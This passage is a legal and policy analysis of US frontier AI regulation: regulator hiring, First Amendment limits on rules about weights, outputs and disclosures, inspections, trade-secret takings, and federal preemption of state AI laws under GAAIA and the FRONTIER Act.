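The office is the safer design in court, but a president could control it more easily, since a single phone call to the commerce secretary could stop an order. After *Slaughter*, the board's advantage in independence is fairly small. Congress could reduce it further by requiring the office to publish its orders, its test results (except for dangerous details) and its reasons for rejecting an auditor's warning.

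### Whether the regulator can hire experts

None of these legal fixes would help a regulator that can't understand the models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July bill establishes the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions. The bill provides no funding, no special hiring authority and very limited power to charge fees, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write several major rules. The earlier GAAIA draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

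That scale stops just below $200,000, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Hiring 100 specialists at a cost of $500,000 each, including overheads, would use half of CAISI's $100 million and leave the rest for computing and other staff. Congress already lets several financial regulators pay more by setting their own scales, and in 2016 it allowed the Food and Drug Administration to pay some scientists as much as the president's $400,000 salary.

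Higher pay might not be enough to attract researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind despite paying much less, which suggests that some researchers also value interesting work and the chance to influence policy. CAISI's recent troubles might put such people off. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argued that the government must start rebuilding its expertise immediately. Congress could start before agreeing on what the regulator may forbid, since testers would be useful under nearly every proposal, including voluntary ones.

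A regulator would need its own experts even if it left the technical work to private auditors, because it would still have to decide which auditors deserve a license and whether their conclusions are right. Officials who can't judge this will either approve whatever the auditors recommend, which weakens the argument that the government made the decision, or overrule them without a good explanation, which a court can reject as arbitrary. If the office ordered the imaginary company to add safeguards against the virus risk, the company's researchers would challenge the evidence in court, and the office would need experts who could answer them.

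## Speech, search and property rights as limits on AI rules

Even a regulator with clear powers from Congress can lose in court if its rules violate a company's constitutional rights. The First Amendment protects speech, the Fourth limits searches, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for property it takes. These protections also bind the states through the Fourteenth Amendment.

In speech cases, the result depends heavily on which test the judge applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, by LawAI researchers Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), describes the three strictest tests in the table below.

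| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws aimed at the content of speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Limits on commercial speech, and rules about conduct that also affect speech | The law serves a substantial interest and isn't much broader than it needs to be |
| *Zauderer* review | Required commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome |
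| Rational basis | Rules that don't affect speech | The government had a legitimate reason |

Debates about AI and free speech often conflate three kinds of regulation: stopping a company from publishing its model's weights, limiting what the model can tell users, and making the company disclose information. A company could win on one of these and lose on the others, since laws rarely survive strict scrutiny but most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* review.

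### Publishing code and model weights

In the 1990s, federal export rules treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, but the State Department refused permission for both. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government then settled.

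*Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, but other courts have followed its reasoning. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that source code can be speech, yet upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that weights have a much weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. People can't read weights, as Bullock and colleagues also noted. Handling a padlock might teach someone more about it than reading a description would, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reached the same conclusion about weights but thought the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which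 engineers write, read and discuss.

Paradis (2024) disagreed in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, arguing that a language model's weights encode a huge collection of human writing selected by its developers. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, Paradis pointed out, would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expressive. Model weights are like a music CD in that people need a machine to read them.

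That example is a good argument against a law that dictates which opinions go into the training data. It is less persuasive against a rule about whether a model can help make a virus, because that rule would apply equally to both models. A developer could reply that the danger comes from what the model communicates. The Supreme Court accepted a similar point in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where it applied a more demanding test to a ban on advising terrorist groups but still upheld the ban. Courts will probably apply intermediate scrutiny to limits on publishing dangerous weights, and a narrow limit has a fair chance of surviving even a stricter test.

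### Whose speech a model's answers are

Several prominent scholars have argued that a chatbot's answers are the protected speech of its developer or user. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argued that they are not anyone's protected speech. Salib is a law professor who advised the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization co-sponsored California's SB 1047.

A model has no constitutional rights of its own. Its developers don't write its answers and often can't predict them, so Salib compares developers to parents, who don't speak through their children. The answers aren't the users' speech either, because users ask questions to get something other than their own thoughts. A corporation's speech rights come from the people in it, so the company isn't speaking if none of them is.

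Salib accepts that users still have some right to receive the answers but considers that right weak. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused to admit. The Supreme Court ruled for the government, requiring little more than a legitimate reason for excluding him. Cass Sunstein attributes that result to the government's special power over immigration. Salib replies that the Court was much more protective in an earlier case about deporting a union organizer, who was already in the United States and so had speech rights.

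*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) went further than Salib. It argued that models have no intentions, so their outputs aren't speech and users have no speech right to receive them.

On the other side, Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026) relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the addressee's First Amendment rights, which supports Barthold's reading over Salib's view that the case was about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. The digital rights group EFF also emphasizes users' right to receive information, and adds that users' instructions help shape the AI's answers.

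Barthold also argues that developers exercise editorial control, as a newspaper does, when they choose training data and set guardrails. This argument fits a model's tone or politics better than its mistakes. A company that spent months trying to stop its model from explaining how to make a virus can't easily claim the explanation as its own expression, and wouldn't want to in a liability suit.

Courts have mostly avoided deciding whether AI output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered a suit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words but declined to hold, at that stage, that the words were speech. The case later settled.

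A newer case concerns Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. On September 4, 2026, the trial judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because Elon Musk's company xAI had waited too long to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the ban violates free speech (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026)). xAI appealed, and gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk's xAI Blocks Minnesota's Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported in October that xAI had since blocked the law.

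A rule about the content of a model's answers faces strict scrutiny if those answers are protected speech, and intermediate scrutiny or something weaker if, as Salib argues, they are not. A narrow rule against instructions for making a virus might survive either way, because few interests are more compelling than preventing an epidemic. Salib worries that strict scrutiny would make lawmakers narrow safety rules that, to be effective, need to be broad and apply well before any harm is imminent.

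### When the government can make a company disclose

The most permissive test for disclosure laws comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" to add that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement because the added statement was factual and uncontroversial, and requiring it was a reasonable way to prevent deception.

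The Supreme Court narrowed this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which struck down a California law requiring anti-abortion pregnancy centers to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice was factual, but the Court said the topic of abortion was far from uncontroversial.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It applied strict scrutiny because the reports made companies take positions on disputed political subjects. But the court suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies. That year the court also blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their products might expose children to harmful content. It treated those assessments as compelled speech even though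 they went to the state in confidence.

Scientific disputes can cause the same problem as political ones. Courts have rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the risk, though the Ninth Circuit allowed a notice about cell phone radiation. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts about a product rather than judgments, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. In *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, the free speech group FIRE objects to compelled disclosure even when it is purely factual. That position would threaten ordinary product labels as well as AI laws.

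### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law applies to companies of any size.

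xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline. The complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI also argued that the law forces it to speak and is too vague.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law on March 4, 2026. He found that the required summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people compare models. He rejected xAI's claim that the law's real purpose was to root out bias, because that idea came from a supporter's testimony, not the statute. But he declined to use the *Zauderer* test, which the Supreme Court has applied only to misleading advertising, and chose intermediate scrutiny. He thought it was too early to decide whether California had asked for more than it needed.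 xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), but Bernal said the company might still win later.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remained in force.

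xAI wants strict scrutiny. California wants the more relaxed test, and so does the brief described on the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page, which argues that accurate information about commercial products helps the public. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. A lawyer for one of the groups supporting California told Transformer that the state would probably win. The judges could also rule for California just because xAI offered too little evidence, which would leave the choice of test unsettled.

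### Four rules under the speech tests

| Rule | Likely test | Risk on speech grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Intermediate, or strict if the judge sees it as opinion on a disputed subject | Moderate |
| Report incidents to an agency in confidence | *Zauderer* or intermediate | Low |
| Summarize training data | Intermediate so far | Low to moderate |
| Get a license before releasing weights | Intermediate, or strict if weights are speech | Moderate with a clear standard, high with a vague one |

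Requirements to publish safety frameworks are harder to defend under the First Amendment than requirements to publish training-data summaries. California's SB 53 lets a company write its own framework, which resembles publishing an existing policy. But the company must also publish summaries of how it assessed catastrophic risk, a term the state defined and people in the industry dispute. These summaries also may not count as commercial speech, because they concern risks such as epidemics, whose victims would mostly not be customers choosing a chatbot.

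A recent ruling on climate disclosures adds to the doubt. On November 9, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. An assessment of catastrophic AI risk is more like a forecast of financial risk than a measurement of emissions.

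If a court applied strict scrutiny, a developer would argue that the state could get the same information privately, without requiring publication. The court might therefore strike down the duty to publish a framework but leave in place the duty to follow one, which regulates conduct.

Confidential incident reports are safer mainly because they describe events. The imaginary company would report that someone stole its weights, for example, without predicting what the thief might do. Branum (2025), in *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap*, cites a 1990 case in which the Supreme Court required a university to give confidential tenure reviews to an agency investigating discrimination. Confidentiality doesn't remove the speech problem, as the child safety case showed, so a reporting rule should require as little opinion as possible.

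A license is the riskiest of the four because it can stop publication before anyone has proved harm. Courts almost never let the government block particular speech in advance because of its content. They more readily accept permit systems that ignore the message, such as those for using a public park, if the law sets definite standards and applicants can go to court. Mark and Scher call such a system an "administrative prior restraint" and think courts would probably uphold a license for releasing models as one. They think courts are less likely to uphold classifying AI research as secret, because the government would have to prove that publishing it posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

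Salib, Rozenshtein and Doni Bloomfield defended SB 1047 on similar grounds in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argued that limits on releasing hazardous models would survive intermediate scrutiny because they depend on what the weights can do, not on any message. But they conceded that a state couldn't deliberately set a standard that no model could meet.

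The lack of an agreed safety test is the main practical objection to licensing, and it is also a constitutional problem. If the law said only that a model must be "safe", officials could reject one because they disliked its politics, and courts strike down permit systems that allow so much discretion. The FRONTIER Act would have assessors weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Making that the test for a license could worsen the problem, because officials would have to judge the value of what the model tells people.

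### Inspections and demands for records

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical company turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the company. But inspection warrants are fairly easy to get, because the agency doesn't need evidence of a violation if it chose the site under a neutral inspection plan.

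Inspectors can enter without a warrant if the owner consents, in an emergency, or if the business belongs to a "closely regulated" industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries (liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Even in those industries, the inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit when officials can search and what they can search.

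Frontier AI has no long history of close regulation. The government could argue that it is more dangerous than running a hotel, and danger mattered in *Patel*, but a bill shouldn't depend on that argument when inspectors can get warrants. An inspector worried that a company would delete its logs could get the warrant before announcing the visit.

An agency usually doesn't need a warrant to demand records. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the demand must be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its work. The company must also be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. The Los Angeles law failed because police could arrest a hotel owner on the spot for refusing to show the guest register. Senator Warner's bill, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, should therefore let a company contest a demand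 before the fines begin. A company can't refuse on the ground that its records are incriminating, because the privilege against self-incrimination protects only people.

Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside each company goes well beyond occasional inspections. The closest precedents are probably the federal inspectors stationed at nuclear plants and slaughterhouses, but those facilities need the government's approval to operate. Without a licensing system, a law requiring AI companies to give evaluators permanent access would be harder to defend, unless the companies consented.

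### Trade secrets as property

A trade secret is valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that forcing a company to reveal a trade secret can be a taking, for which the government owes compensation. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and Congress later let the agency publish much of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

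The result depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted before the 1972 guarantee, or for data it submitted after 1978, when it knew the agency might disclose the data but submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell pesticides. Where there was a taking, the usual remedy was payment rather than an order blocking disclosure.

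Advance notice helps a government but may not be enough. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for farmers' property, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. Developers will compare their models to raisins. The pesticide comparison, which regulators will make, is better for a model that might help make a virus, but even makers of dangerous products have won such cases. In 2002, a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made public the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

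AB 2013 is more exposed to this claim than most AI laws because it covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California enacted it. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests this could strengthen xAI's case. But xAI must first identify a trade secret that the law would make it reveal, and Bernal found its claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI itself have published summaries of their training data in general terms.

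SB 53 avoids most of the takings problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. A law that made companies lend their model weights to government testers would probably not be a taking, as long as the testers kept the weights secret. A leak could destroy much of the weights' value, so the law should also specify who would pay for the loss.

### The safest designs so far

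No court is known to have struck down a frontier safety law on speech, search or property grounds. The AI laws that have faced constitutional challenges mostly concern other subjects. FIRE points to *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal court struck down California's restrictions on AI-generated election content. xAI sued Colorado over a discrimination law, and Anthropic's successful speech claim in California was about retaliation. But frontier safety laws are so new that companies have had little reason or time to sue.

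The design with the least legal risk would require specific precautions, have companies report facts confidentially to an agency, and let them object to a demand before paying a penalty. Arnold's call for mandatory incident reports with power to investigate could fit this design. However, outside researchers and customers would learn little and couldn't easily tell whether the regulator was doing its job. A legislature that also wants publication could require it in a separate section, so that confidential reporting would continue if a court struck down the publication requirement.

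## When Congress overrides state AI laws

Congress can override a state AI law even if the law violates nobody's constitutional rights. Republicans in Congress began trying to override state AI laws in spring 2025, at first without offering federal rules to replace them. Two of the newest proposals as of November 2026 would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. None of these measures had become law by early December.

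### Kinds of preemption

Preemption is express when a statute specifies which state laws it displaces. The GAAIA draft would do this by barring states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

Courts can also find preemption when Congress hasn't mentioned it. Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law would defeat what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, if Congress made the results of virus tests on AI models secret for security reasons, a state couldn't make companies publish them.

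Field preemption applies when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for the states. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) gives nuclear power as an example. Courts decided that federal law displaced state rules on building and operating reactors, as well as state laws motivated by fear of radiation, but they let many other state laws about nuclear plants stand. If Congress created a detailed licensing system for training frontier models, a court might decide that California couldn't run its own, though the state could still regulate data centers' water use.

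A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which doesn't. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while GAAIA would give them 15 days. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal one were a floor, but a federal ceiling would give companies 15 days everywhere.

### The moratorium and what followed

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. Senate supporters later called the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, tied it to broadband grants and exempted "generally applicable" laws. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

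The exemption for generally applicable laws would have decided which state laws survived. Bullock describes a generally applicable law as one that affects AI only incidentally, in the same way as it affects other technologies. A ban on fraud qualifies because it applies whether the fraudster uses a telephone or a chatbot. California's AB 2013 doesn't qualify, because it applies only to AI developers. A general law with special rules for AI is harder to classify. California's consumer privacy act covers many kinds of business, but its regulations include rules for companies that use personal data to train automated decision systems. A judge who looked at the whole act might call it generally applicable, while one who looked only at those rules probably wouldn't.

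A late Senate version made the exemption less certain by protecting general laws only if they addressed AI without "undue or disproportionate burden". An AI company could then have argued that even an ordinary consumer protection law placed an undue burden on it.

Many supporters of the moratorium said Congress would write federal rules later. Bullock replied that banning state laws first would make federal rules less likely, because members who wanted preemption would already have it and would have less reason to bargain.

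On November 20, 2025, Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but the final bill left it out. Bullock had noted that an ordinary bill would need seven Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so its sponsors would have to offer some federal regulation in exchange. The White House released a draft framework for legislation in March 2026, as its December executive order had required, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026) agreed with Bullock that preemption would take a bipartisan compromise.

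### Dividing authority one issue at a time

Bullock wanted Congress and the states to divide authority over AI one issue at a time, over several years, instead of a moratorium. The argument is mostly historical. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred state laws on their "rates, routes, or services" but not those on damaged luggage or airport zoning. By then governments had decades of experience with air travel. Cities were the first to regulate electricity, states began taking over in 1907, and Congress intervened in 1935 after courts struck down state rules on interstate sales. Lawmakers could not have divided that authority sensibly in the 1880s, when electricity first reached American homes.

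Bullock concludes that Congress should preempt only fairly narrow categories of state law that it already understands, roughly in proportion to the federal rules it adopts. For example, a federal transparency law for frontier developers could replace similar state laws, but not state rules on self-driving cars. Congress can also decide that nobody should regulate something, as it did with airline fares, but it should make that choice deliberately. Bullock adds that any ban on state AI laws should be short, and suggests that even three years may be too long, since ChatGPT was less than three years old when the essay came out.

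Dean Ball proposed a trade in which Congress would require transparency from frontier developers and, for three years, block state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mandatory disclosures and mental health. Bullock thought the scope was about right, except that the mental health category was much too broad.

The best objection to this approach is that it needs a series of small laws, which Congress rarely passes. Bullock concedes that polarization makes such laws harder to pass than in the twentieth century, and that premature state rules can be difficult to undo. Colorado offers mixed evidence on whether such rules are hard to undo, because the state loosened its AI Act without any federal statute, but only after xAI sued.

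### What GAAIA would trade

GAAIA offered substantial federal rules in exchange for preemption. Its main sponsors were Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would place its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. The draft defines them much as the state laws do, with the 10^26 threshold and annual revenue above $500 million. Within a year of enactment, each developer would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses internally. It would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor and give the auditor unredacted records.

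Developers with revenue above $50 million would have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they released it. They would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours to tell the police if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

In return, states would be barred for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate model development. The main federal duties would expire with this ban, but some would start later. The ban would apparently begin on enactment, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Until then, they might have no enforceable duty under state or federal law to publish a framework.

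The revenue test creates another gap. A new laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no sales would be exempt from all of GAAIA's frontier duties, but the ban would still protect it from state laws on model development. California's SB 53 currently requires even developers without revenue to report serious incidents.

State attorneys general could choose to receive companies' confidential reports and sue over violations. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state would have to pause its case while the federal one was pending. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file its own suit and settle for very little.

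The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, DLA Piper reported. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry and labor groups also objected.

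### Why Bullock called GAAIA the best proposal yet and still opposed it

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged GAAIA the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but "net-negative as written". He thought its federal rules would accomplish more than the state laws they were copied from, mainly because the Commerce Department could add detail by regulation. Under California's law, xAI can comply with a short, general safety framework, and the state can't realistically demand a better one. GAAIA would let the department set a minimum standard for these frameworks.

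The Illinois act and GAAIA differ in the same way on audits. Illinois requires audits, but developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. Under GAAIA, CAISI would license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licenses of bad auditors.

Bullock also wanted a statute because of what happened to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, when the administration used export controls to bar the company from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public, including Americans. Bullock described this as an improvised licensing system that might have exceeded officials' legal powers and that gave the company no due process, whereas Congress could at least provide a proper procedure.

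Bullock found some faults in the federal rules. GAAIA would protect employees who report a violation of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that is legal. It is also unclear about what happens to a company that ignores its auditor's advice. Trahan's office was open to fixing both. Bullock also admitted that the rules would depend on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had generally been skeptical about AI safety.

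Bullock's main objection was to the ban on state laws. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which can cover a law that merely refers to AI, but arguably broader than "expressly regulates" in the federal spam law, which covers only state laws that name the forbidden subject. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as how it is worded.

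In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode California's ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk. Federal law kept states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court found that the sales ban was such a rule in practice. By the same logic, GAAIA might override a state child safety law for chatbots if companies could obey the state law only by retraining their models.

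Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet passed. If AI becomes more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, states may want rules that seemed politically impossible in 2026, and GAAIA would block many of them. Congress might then do nothing further, leaving the country with a framework designed for weaker models.

### The narrower reading

The most detailed reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, argues that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where GAAIA refers to the development of an AI *model*. The draft defines a model as a set of weights, and development as the work done on them before deployment. Relatively few companies do that work, while hundreds of thousands of AI products use models that someone else trained. Most state AI laws concern those products, and GAAIA expressly preserves state laws on what happens after deployment.

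The essay then goes through Bullock's examples. Texas bans AI systems made to produce child abuse images, but its attorney general can't seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Idaho requires chatbot operators to protect minors and respond to signs of suicidal thinking. Operators can do this with filters, account settings and crisis procedures, without retraining a model. The law also doesn't make a model's developer liable for another company's chatbot.

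The essay has the better reading of laws about AI products. According to GAAIA's findings, its purpose is to preempt laws "specifically targeting" model development, and Bullock concedes that the meat inspection statute was worded more broadly. But some laws might be impossible to obey without retraining a model, and the essay only expresses doubt that courts would apply the ban to them. OpenAI and Anthropic both train models and sell chatbots, so they would have good reason to test the point in court.

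Bullock's concern about future frontier laws also remains under the narrower reading, since both sides agree that GAAIA would block new state rules on training dangerous models. Bullock said much of the opposition would disappear if the sponsors limited the ban to the kinds of frontier law that GAAIA would replace.

### GAAIA's clause applied to five cases

Under GAAIA, California could no longer enforce the central requirement of SB 53, that companies write and follow a framework for deciding whether a model meets safety thresholds. GAAIA's definition of development includes making that decision before deployment. But SB 53 also requires reports when a company releases a model and after serious incidents, and GAAIA's exception for deployment may protect those duties. Trahan's office said that GAAIA would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws, but Roll Call noted that the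 bill doesn't distinguish federalizing them from preempting them. A court would give more weight to the bill's words than to a sponsor's summary, so California could reasonably keep demanding reports about models already on sale.

New York's RAISE Act would lose most of the same provisions. New York also probably couldn't require an ownership filing from a company that was only training a model, but it could argue that operating a model comes after deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that GAAIA has no similar filing requirement, so if New York lost, the federal government wouldn't necessarily collect the information instead.

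GAAIA would probably override AB 2013, California's training-data law. Trahan's office and Bullock both list it as overridden, and the essay agrees about at least part of it. California could reply that a developer has to publish the required summary of its training data only when it makes a system available to the public. This argument is weaker than the one for incident reports, because the summary describes training, which is plainly part of development.

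Colorado's SB 26-189 mostly regulates companies that use automated systems, such as employers and lenders, and GAAIA would leave their duties in place. The essay is probably right that most of the law would survive, although Bullock thought GAAIA would almost certainly override it. The law's duties on developers are less certain to survive. Under GAAIA, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model to screen job applicants becomes the developer of the new version, so it might claim protection from those duties.

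Suppose the imaginary company releases its model, a user makes the virus, and a victim's family sues the company for negligence. GAAIA's ban would not stop the suit, because it preserves "any remedy existing under the common law". The company could still argue that the suit conflicts with other federal rules.

That argument succeeded in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which a driver injured in a car without an airbag sued Honda. Although the federal safety statute preserved common-law claims, the Supreme Court blocked the suit, 5–4, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. The AI company would need a similar federal choice, such as a Commerce Department rule deliberately allowing several ways to test for virus risk. Without one, the family's suit should go ahead.

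The family would have much more trouble suing the company's auditor. GAAIA would protect licensed auditors from suits over catastrophic harm unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

### The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban

In the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan dropped the ban on state laws about model development. The bill would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. It regulates all three subjects itself, so it comes much closer to following Bullock's advice. It also expressly preserves state laws protecting minors, which removes most of the dispute over chatbots.

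Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement that Capitol Releases reposted. Carson's group, ARI, was less satisfied, judging by the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

States would keep more power under this bill than under GAAIA. California could probably revive SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their largest models, because that isn't a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. But it couldn't require a license based on catastrophic risk, since the section on audits also covers approvals that developers need before training or releasing a model. The bill's ban on state laws has no end date, whereas GAAIA's would have lasted three years.

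The word "new" is ambiguous because it could mean any duty that federal law doesn't already impose, or only duties that states create after the act passes. Under the second meaning, SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws would survive. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office says the ban is aimed at those laws, but the bill doesn't name them. Congress could settle the question by listing the laws it wants to override or setting a cutoff date.

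The ban may also cover small models, despite the bill's name. Its incident-reporting clause refers to "an AI model", while the federal duty to report applies only to developers of frontier models. A state might therefore be unable to require safety reports from the developer of a small medical model, even though no federal agency would receive them either. The state could argue that the heading refers to "frontier AI", but Congress should put that limit in the clause itself.

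| State law or claim | GAAIA draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework duty falls; release and incident reports are arguable | Arguable, because of "new" |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53; ownership filing is arguable | Arguable, because of "new" |
| AB 2013 | Probably falls | Probably survives |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Mostly survives; some developer duties are arguable | Probably survives |
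| Negligence suit against a developer | Survives unless it conflicts with a federal rule | Probably survives on the same condition |

### A floor for the states to build on

In November 2026 Trahan, who had sponsored a federal ceiling on state AI laws in June, proposed a plan that would let states keep stricter laws, alongside the new Office of AI Security. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which takes the same approach to state law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

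Supporters of a single national rule see this as a mistake. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes their argument that consistent standards support innovation and reduce fragmentation. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act's uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The argument is strongest for training, because a company usually trains one model for the whole country. If it changes that model to satisfy California, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they have no vote in California. Bullock agrees that the federal government would ideally do most of the regulation of frontier development.

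The patchwork of state frontier AI laws is a modest burden so far, because the three laws are so similar that a company can often comply with all of them by following the strictest. The burden would grow if states required different safety tests or incompatible safeguards. A federal law that only set minimum standards wouldn't prevent that, although courts could still strike down a state rule that conflicted with federal law.

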